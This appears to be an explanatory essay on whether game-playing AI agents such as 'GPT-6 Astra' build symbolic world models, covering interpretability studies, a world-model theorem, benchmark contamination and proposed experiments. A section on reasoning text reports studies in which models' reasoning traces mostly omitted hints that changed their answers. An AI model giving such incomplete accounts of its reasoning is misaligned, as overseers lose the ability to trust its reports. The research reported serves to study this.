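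Each tile applies a permutation, or rearrangement, to the four directions. In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) trained language models to read a series of permutations and predict where each object ends up. The models learned two methods, neither of which updates the arrangement one step at a time. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it would run out of them if it used that step-by-step method on a long series.

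The researchers call one the associative algorithm. It combines neighbouring permutations in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, and so on. Eight tiles take three rounds instead of eight steps. This gives the right answer because the grouping makes no difference as long as the order stays the same:

$$(p_1 p_2)(p_3 p_4) = ((p_1 p_2)\,p_3)\,p_4$$

The other method first narrows the possibilities using parity, which is easy to track. Every permutation is either even or odd, depending on whether it takes an even or odd number of swaps to produce. In the example with the tiles, eight arrangements of the controls are possible. Both tiles are odd, so after an even number of tiles only four arrangements remain. Parity can't determine whether left now means up or down, because both of those arrangements are even. The network then uses the associative method to choose among the remaining arrangements.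 A single network can therefore combine an easily tracked regularity with an exact procedure, which makes it hard to classify as simply "statistical" or "symbolic".

Li, Guo and Andreas trained or fine-tuned their models on this task, whereas an agent in a new game must discover from a few examples what each tile does. However, the agent doesn't have to work out the whole history at once. If its notes contain the line "left = up", it only has to update that line when the figure touches another tile.

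### Graded variables and changes of surface form

Ideally, a variable would carry no trace of its value, but the outputs of the abstraction heads in Llama-3.1 70B still reflect which word filled the variable. In the first version of their paper, Yang and colleagues wrote that the model probably implements an approximate version of the symbolic computation. They suggested that this could explain content effects, in which a model reasons better about some subjects than others even though the logic is the same. Psychologists have found such effects in people too.

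In defence, the later version reports that a decoder trained to tell ABA from ABB with one set of words was more than 98% accurate with completely different words, so part of the heads' output represents the rule independently of the words. This shows that the information is available to later layers, but not that they use only that part of the output.

McCoy and colleagues found a similar mixture when they trained decoders to reconstruct a complicated sentence from a language model's representation of the full stop at its end. The decoders often did better with the clean equation's version of this representation than with the model's own activations. McCoy and colleagues take this as a sign that the symbolic structure is real but noisy.

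Yang and colleagues found that the symbolic induction heads are largely the same heads that produce function vectors (the correlation was 0.86). A function vector carries a task, such as "give the opposite", and can make a model perform it in another prompt. *A Pre-Specified Construction-Confirmation Test of Operation-Level Causal Transfer* (2026) reports that an earlier paper showed these vectors can change a model's behaviour but vary with the input's format. If a representation of "opposite" depends on whether the prompt is a list or a question, it is not fully abstract.

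Performance also varies between tasks with the same structure. In the letter-string analogies, Llama-3.1 70B scored 99.2% when a letter had to move forward in the alphabet and 82.0% when it had to move back, although a program would need only a change of sign to switch between the two.

### Right answers from two different mechanisms

In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) deliberately produced both kinds of solution. They trained small networks from scratch on the ABA and ABB rules, with one complete example per prompt. To test whether a network used an abstract variable, they averaged its activations over 1,000 prompts for each rule, which removes most information about particular words. They then added the difference between the two averages to the activations for a new prompt and counted how often this changed the answer to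 the one the other rule would give.

When the networks first reached 95% accuracy, the flip rate was 0% with a vocabulary of 50 words, 5% with 100, and close to 100% with 500 or more. The networks with small vocabularies had learned to answer correctly without relying on the variable. When Li and Webb kept training them long after they had learned the task, the flip rate eventually rose sharply. With 100 words, adding more rules also raised the flip rate, from 5% with two rules to 95% with ten.

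In another experiment, each word appeared in only one position during training, either A or B. Networks trained with 100 words did well on ordinary test questions but failed when the words switched positions. Networks trained with larger vocabularies succeeded even after the switch. Yang and colleagues had argued that reliably solving such patterns by itself strongly suggests symbol processing. Li and Webb's results suggest that this inference is risky unless the test breaks the associations a network could have learned.

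The networks trained in *Emergence of symbolic abstraction heads for in-context learning in large language models* (2025) had the same design as the smallest GPT-2, so GPT-2's lack of reliable abstraction heads was probably due to its training data and not to its size or design. The paper also reports that two layers are enough to learn an abstract template.

Li and Webb reproduced only part of the original mechanism. Their transformers had abstraction heads but no symbolic induction or retrieval heads. The transformers stored the two words of the unfinished line in separate directions of the activations and rotated them, depending on the rule, so that the right word could become the output. Networks without any attention heads also had flip rates of 100%, and nobody yet knows how they reach that rate.

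### Symbolic mechanism or statistical approximation

These results could mean that large models implement symbolic mechanisms and that the traces of particular words are harmless noise. They could also mean that the models interpolate between cases they have seen, and that their variables are averages that look cleaner in simple experiments than they are.

Researchers could test this by deleting the information about word identity from the abstraction heads' outputs in a large model, while leaving the part that represents the rule. If the traces are noise, the model should still answer correctly. If it relies on them, its accuracy should fall, and fall most for unusual words. McCoy and colleagues' equation comes close to such a test, because it uses the same vector for a word in every role, and replacing the model's activations with the equation's output did little harm. But their inputs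 were not especially unusual.

Another useful test would change the surface of the prompts but keep the rule, for example by using rare words, a new layout or more variables. The results would favour a symbolic mechanism if accuracy stayed consistent and the model used the same attention heads, or an approximation if accuracy gradually fell as the prompts became less like ordinary text. In the existing evidence, the flips and edits succeed too often for the variables to be an illusion, but the dependence on format and the weak effects in word analogies suggest that the variables are not fully general.

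### From three words to a game

No published study appears to have repeated Yang and colleagues' full set of tests on a large reasoning model in 2026. McCoy and colleagues' work on GPT-OSS-20b comes closest, but it tests for structured combinations of parts, not for the three kinds of attention head.

The tasks are also much smaller than a game. Yang and colleagues' main prompts contain eight words, two variables and one of two rules. An ARC-AGI-3 game has thousands of cells on every screen and, on average, more than a dozen mechanisms. A player has to find the objects before binding anything to them, while the words in a prompt are already separate symbols. The player also has to choose experiments and keep a rule available for hundreds of moves, instead of applying it once to the next word.

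## What notes, code and scores show about internal representations

Several internal processes could lead an agent to write down the right rules for a game and then win it, and all of them can produce much the same notes, code and score.

### Four explanations of a winning agent

Suppose an agent on the 10-by-10 board touches the reversing tile and writes "controls now reversed" in its notes. From then on, it presses right to move left.

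The network may already represent the reversal in its activations and use that representation to choose its moves, in which case the note is only a partial transcript of it. If so, researchers should be able to find the rule in the activations before the agent writes it down. The agent should also play about as well if they delete the note, provided that the evidence for the rule is still in view. The Othello and Sokoban experiments show that networks can hold and use models of this kind, but each of those networks had trained extensively on a single game.

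Alternatively, the notes may themselves be the world model. The network would read a note about the controls, apply it to the next move and rewrite it when something changes, without representing the whole game at once. Such an agent should follow its notes even when they are wrong, and play badly without them. Astra's scores fit this explanation, since they were much lower when only visible notes carried over. So does the finding that language models handled a hidden grid much better when the prompt listed the coordinates.

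A third possibility is that training taught the network a general routine for writing solvers, in which it divides the picture into objects, tries each key, records the effects, then searches for a route. If so, agents would write similar tools in every game and do worse in games that those tools don't suit. The PRO-LONG agents wrote simulators and breadth-first searches without being asked, which fits this explanation. They also abandoned most of their scripts, which makes sense if writing a new solver is easy.

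Finally, the games may resemble games in the network's training data. If so, the network should do well when the resemblance is real but make mistakes when it is superficial. GPT-5.5 mistook LS20 for Breakout, which shows that models do fall back on familiar games, though doing so did not help in that case.

More than one of these explanations can be true. A trained routine might produce notes that then serve as the model, for example.

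In the Standard harness, the agent's only memory of the game between turns is the visible conversation, so anything it learned earlier and still uses must come from that text. The network may rebuild a full model of the game from the text every turn or only look up the line it needs. The Provider Adapter runs also carry over reasoning state that ARC Prize can't see, so the agent may remember things that aren't in the visible conversation.

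### How new the games were

Outsiders can't inspect the training data of Astra or its competitors, so they can't easily rule out that the models already knew the games. The public games have been available since March 2026, and models trained after that may have seen the games, replays or published solutions. ARC Prize protects the semi-private games, which providers see only as requests to their models. Astra is therefore unlikely to have scored 99.9% on those games by memorising them.

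Knowing the public games may not help much with the hidden ones. A prize-winner in the Kaggle competition told ARC Prize that results on the public games did not reliably predict results on the leaderboard.

A model can practise for a game it has never seen. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how a developer could train a model this way for the two earlier ARC-AGI benchmarks, which consist of static puzzles on coloured grids. The developer has the model invent and solve similar puzzles, checks the solutions automatically, trains the model on the reasoning behind the correct ones, and repeats the process. After millions of puzzles, almost any new one will be close to something the model has practised.

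ARC Prize believes that this has happened with both benchmarks, whether or not developers intended it. Its evidence is a reasoning trace from Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The prompt presented the grids as numbers and mentioned neither the benchmark nor colours, yet the model wrote "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", the colours ARC-AGI uses for those numbers. This is good evidence that the training data included ARC-AGI material, but it does not show that Google generated puzzles by the million or how much the material raised the score.

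The same method would suit ARC-AGI-3. Its games signal when a player completes a level, so a developer can check success automatically, and they all share one simple format of screens and inputs. Language models can also write small grid games. ARC Prize made the hidden games different from the public ones, which protects against practice on variations of the public games, but less well against practice on a very wide range of invented games that draw on the same core knowledge. Developers don't disclose their training environments, so outsiders can't tell whether any of them did this. OpenAI's statement that its settings don't specifically target ARC-AGI-3 was about the harness, not its training.

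According to Hacker News users, Chollet said a frontier model would saturate ARC-AGI-3 "in about a year, though it depends on how much it gets explicitly targeted". In February, before the release, he had written that scores would rise quickly if the big laboratories targeted the benchmark as they had targeted ARC-AGI-2. Astra reached 99.9% after about six months, and Chollet concluded that progress had been twice as fast as he expected. Because his forecast depended on targeting, the early result could be due to faster progress, heavier targeting or both.

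He had also told Fast Company that any rapid improvement in scores would represent real progress towards artificial general intelligence, according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*. This is hard to reconcile with his February warning, unless targeted practice itself produces a general ability to learn new games. That is possible, because a model that had practised on a million varied games could have learned a routine that works on nearly any small game. Whether the next game was "familiar" would then be a matter of degree, and it would be more useful to ask how different a game can be from the training games before the model fails.

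### What "emergent" can mean here

Astra's notation is emergent in the weak sense that nobody asked for a shorthand in ARC Prize's prompt. The planner also qualifies, since nobody asked for one in PRO-LONG's prompt.

A behaviour is emergent in a stronger sense if training neither demonstrated nor rewarded it. Nobody outside OpenAI can check this for Astra, and training could plausibly have rewarded the behaviour indirectly. Training that rewards only success on long tasks also reinforces whatever notes helped the model succeed, and short, exact notes probably help more than vague ones.

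The word can also suggest that something appeared suddenly, which the evidence does not support. ARC Prize had seen similar notes from other models and singled out Astra's for their precision and density.

### A theorem about capable agents

Fast Company Middle East quoted the view that a high score on ARC-AGI-3 would require "small amounts of world modeling and continual learning". If so, a high score would be evidence of a world model. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove a theorem of this kind in *General agents contain world models*.

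They assume an environment with finitely many states and at least two actions, where the agent can get from any state to any other and the rules never change. The agent sees the whole state, receives a goal, and always makes the same choice in the same situation. A goal is either a sequence of subgoals, such as "reach state $s$, take action $a$, land in state $s'$", or a choice between several sequences. Its depth $n$ is the number of subgoals in the longest sequence.

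The agent also has to be competent. For every goal $\psi$ up to depth $n$, its chance of success must be at least a fraction $1-\delta$ of the best possible chance:

$$P(\psi \mid \text{agent}) \ge (1-\delta)\, \max_{\pi} P(\psi \mid \pi)$$

where $\pi$ ranges over all possible ways of acting. Now let $P$ be the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. The theorem says that someone who gives the agent different goals and watches its choices can calculate an estimate $\hat{P}$ with an error of at most

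$$|\hat{P} - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

If $P$ is 0.7, the depth is 101 and $\delta$ is 0.1, the estimate is within 0.068 of the true value. At a depth of 10,001, with the other values unchanged, it is within 0.007. The more complex the goals an agent can handle, the more accurately its choices reveal how the environment works.

In the proof, the agent in effect places bets. For example, a door might open with probability $p$ each time the agent pushes it. Before pushing it ten times, the agent must press one of two buttons. With A, it wins if the door opens at most $r$ times, and with B, it wins if the door opens more than $r$ times. If $p = 0.7$, the chance of at most six openings is 35%, and the chance of at most seven is 62%, so an optimal agent presses B when $r$ is 6 and A when $r$ is 7. An observer who sees the agent switch at 7 can estimate $p$ as 7/10, although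 the agent has never stated a probability. A less competent agent may switch too early or too late, so the error bound depends on $\delta$.

In a deterministic game, every transition probability is 0 or 1, so $P(1-P)$ is zero and the bound allows no error. One choice between two bets is enough to recover each transition. Pressing A wins if the left key then moves the figure to column 3, and pressing B wins if the key moves it anywhere else. Only one bet can succeed, and an agent with any $\delta$ below 1 has to choose it.

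ARC-AGI-3 doesn't meet the theorem's conditions. An agent can't go back to a level it has finished, it may not see the full state, and it faces one unstated goal per level. A perfect score on the public games shows that an agent can reach 183 particular goals, far fewer than every goal up to some depth. Fewer goals would suffice for the theorem, since the proof uses only $n$ bets for each transition, but a benchmark score doesn't include those bets either.

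Richens and colleagues also tested their method on agents that did not meet the competence condition, in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. The agents failed completely at some goals at every depth tested, so the theorem did not guarantee an accurate result. The average error of the recovered transition probabilities was still low, and fell roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ as the agents learned to handle deeper goals.

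Richens and colleagues prove a second theorem about agents that only have to bring about a result on the next step. The choices of an optimal agent of this kind need not reveal anything about the transition probabilities, because the agent can play perfectly by knowing which action is most likely to work, without knowing how likely that action is to work.

### Where the theorem places the model

The theorem concerns the agent's policy, the mapping from histories and goals to actions. Richens and colleagues conclude that a capable agent's activations must encode a world model, because the policy is a function of the activations. This follows if the agent is only a network. If the agent also reads notes and runs programs, its policy depends on those too, so the theorem applies to the whole agent, not just the network.

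For example, suppose a network only passes each goal to the `plan` function from the earlier example and copies the first move of the returned route. Its choices would reveal every rule of the reversing-tile game, as the theorem says. But its activations would only need to contain the goal and the route, while the transition function would be in `engine`. Without the program, the network might be unable to choose good moves. To establish that the network itself contains the world model, researchers would have to show that the network is still competent when it receives only the screens, the past actions and a goal.

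The theorem doesn't show that the model is symbolic either. Its estimate is a list of probabilities, one for each combination of state, action and next state. A huge table of the best move for every goal would pass the test as well as a few compact rules would. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that they proved only that the policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses it, for instance to plan. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) points out that the term is now so broad that any policy can count as implicitly containing a world model. Astra very probably has a world model in this sense, but ARC Prize's claim about compact symbolic models is much stronger.

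*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that act partly at random and can't see the full state. It also simplifies the bets, so that the agent chooses between a run of $r$ successes and a run of $m$ failures. The agent's choice shows whether $p^r$ or $(1-p)^m$ is larger. In the door example, an optimal agent prefers three openings in a row to one failure, because 0.343 is more than 0.3, but prefers one failure to four openings in a row, because 0.240 is less than 0.3. These two choices place $p$ between 0.68 and 0.72.

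Cifuentes finds one consequence of the extension counterintuitive. If all states look the same, an agent can achieve the proof's goals by moving at random after its first choice, without ever knowing that it has achieved them. It still needs to know the transition probabilities for that first choice, but only because the goals refer to hidden states. If the goals referred only to what the agent can see, it might not need to know the underlying world at all, though Cifuentes leaves open how much it would need to know. In the reversing-tile game, it would need to know something hidden, because it can't reliably reach a visible column without accounting for the reversal.

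### Does reasoning text reflect the computation?

Two studies from 2025 give reasons to doubt that a model's written reasoning faithfully describes its computation, so readers may not be able to work out its internal world model from the text.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint that pointed to a particular answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its reasoning trace acknowledged the hint. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%, so in most cases the trace left out something that had changed the answer.

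This suggests that notes are not a full transcript, but a partial transcript can still be accurate. A model can also easily leave out a hint, since it can usually find another justification for the answer. But a plan with dozens of steps may be much harder to carry out unless the model writes it down.

In *Beyond Semantics*, Stechly and colleagues trained small transformers to find routes through mazes. Each training example contained a maze, a record of a standard search algorithm solving it, and the solution. In one version, the researchers paired each maze with the record from a different maze. Networks trained on these mismatched records found routes about as well as networks trained on the correct ones, and sometimes did better on unfamiliar types of maze. Intermediate text can therefore improve a network's answers even if it doesn't describe a valid way of reaching them.

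The network didn't need these search records to know where the walls were, because the maze was always in the prompt. Game notes are different, because a note about a reversed control, or about a button that Astra tested 200 moves ago, may hold information that is nowhere else in the context. If somebody swapped Astra's notes between two games, the button positions would be wrong and its clicks would probably miss.

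The game also tests the notes to some extent. If Astra writes that a click at (39,4) shortens a part and then clicks there as part of a plan, an error in the note shows up on the next screen. A successful click confirms that the note was correct, but not whether Astra relied on it or worked out the position again from the screen.

### Marcus and Chollet on Astra

In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of language models, welcomed ARC Prize's findings. For nearly a decade he has campaigned for neurosymbolic systems, which combine neural networks with symbolic models, and he found it "*extraordinarily* vindicating" that an OpenAI product explicitly creates and manipulates symbolic world models.

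He calls his reaction "VERY tentative" in a footnote reproduced in *On Progress Toward AGI*, a Physics Forums thread started by gleem. His subtitle says that Astra can build such models "to some unknown extent", and he thinks the key question is how robust this ability is. He also regrets that so little is known about how the system works.

Symbols in a system's output don't imply symbols in its architecture. A person can do algebra on paper without having equations built into the brain, and a network can write Python without containing a Python interpreter. Whether this answers Marcus depends on which claim Astra is supposed to vindicate. Astra's notes support the claim that symbolic models are useful for solving unfamiliar problems, though they don't prove that Astra needed such models. Without information about Astra's design, the notes can't support the claim that a system needs built-in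 symbolic machinery. If Astra turned out to be an ordinary transformer, its success would count against that claim.

The reply also has limits. The experiments on attention heads found something close to variables and binding inside ordinary transformers, so a network can develop symbol-like processing that its designers didn't build in. And when Astra ran code in PRO-LONG, the complete agent included a Python interpreter, which is symbolic machinery, although in the official tests Astra had no interpreter and worked only with text.

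In December 2024, Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage listed ten tasks for a bet about what AI could do by the end of 2027. One task, a more demanding test of robustness, was to learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours and solve original puzzles in its world. ARC-AGI-3 comes closer to this than most benchmarks, but its games are small, deterministic and closed-ended.

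Chollet's reading is more favourable. According to Beam AI's *GPT-6 Astra Scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3*, he saw new behaviour in the reasoning traces, including efficient symbolic modelling of unfamiliar environments and a notation that Astra had invented. Such behaviour had previously required elaborate software around the model. He declined to call Astra artificial general intelligence because only benchmark scores were available so far. Beam AI's paraphrase calls for some caution, because the company sells AI agents and its article gives Astra's Standard score as about 66% instead of 62.7%. Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026) reports that Chollet also now expects artificial general intelligence sooner than he had forecast.

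Marcus and Chollet both see symbolic modelling in the notes, and both want to know how far the ability extends beyond these games. Neither bases his interpretation on measurements of Astra's activations.

### Experiments that could separate the explanations

The table shows what each explanation predicts in its pure form.

| Experiment | Notes as a transcript | Notes as the model | Solver-writing routine | Familiar games |
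|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falsify a rule in the notes | Agent overrides the note if the evidence is in view | Agent follows the note until a move fails | False rule enters the next program and fails replay | Agent goes back to the rule of the game it knows |
| Change a mechanic during play | Activations reflect the change before the notes do | Play changes only after the notes do | Agent repeats its usual tests and repairs the program | Quick recovery only if the new mechanic is a common one |
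| Probe before the agent writes the rule | Rule is readable, and editing it changes the next move | Rule is not readable yet | Next step of the routine is readable, but not the rule | Identity of the known game is readable early |
| Forbid notes | Small loss while the evidence is in view | Large loss | Large loss where a solution needs a program | Small loss on familiar types of game, large on strange ones |

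The first experiment needs only control of the harness. Suppose the controls are reversed, the figure is in column 4 and the goal is in column 3, so the correct key is right. Between turns, the researchers change "reversed" to "normal" in the notes. An agent that relies on the note will press left. The researchers would have to keep the earlier screens visible to the agent, because otherwise the note would be its only source of information about the controls and every explanation would predict the same mistake.

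Researchers could also replace the agent's note with "left now moves right" and see what the agent does when it needs to go up. If it applies its notes line by line, it will press up as usual. If it uses the notes to build a model of the whole game, it may suspect that the vertical controls are reversed too.

Published experiments have come close to putting a false rule in an agent's notes, but Fox and colleagues deleted all the agent's files at once, and Han and colleagues added note files as a whole. A false rule would be more informative because the agent could still write notes, and only their content would be wrong.

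AutumnBench's change-detection test already changes a rule during play, and Wu and colleagues tracked Claude Opus 5 as it played M0R0, where a control switches direction between levels. Both studies recorded what the models did and wrote. To tell the explanations apart, researchers would also need the model's activations when it receives the first unexpected screen, before it has written anything about it.

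Timing is also the main difficulty in probing for a rule the model hasn't yet written down. Researchers would train the probe on other playthroughs, apply it to each turn before the rule appears in the text, and edit the activations to confirm any early detection. They would need a model with public weights that can play well, because testing a small model that never finds the rule can't show whether a stronger one represents it before writing it down.

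A test could forbid notes by letting the agent reply only with an action and having the harness keep only the screens. The earlier models that replied with only an action played under similar conditions, but they were much weaker than Astra, and old screens dropped out of their context. The test should also limit private reasoning within each turn, because a model could otherwise write out all the rules in private every turn. If an agent still won unfamiliar games with neither notes nor private reasoning, its model of the game would have to be in its activations.

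None of these experiments completely rules out the possibility that models relied on games they already knew. A direct test would change a game's rules and appearance separately. Han and colleagues' 3D versions of the public games come close to changing only the appearance. VISTA still played them well, so its knowledge was not tied to the original pictures, although it could already have known the rules. To change only the rules, researchers could build versions of TU93 whose patrols look the same but run away from the player. Each version would be new for only one test, because a commercial provider receives every screen the model sees.
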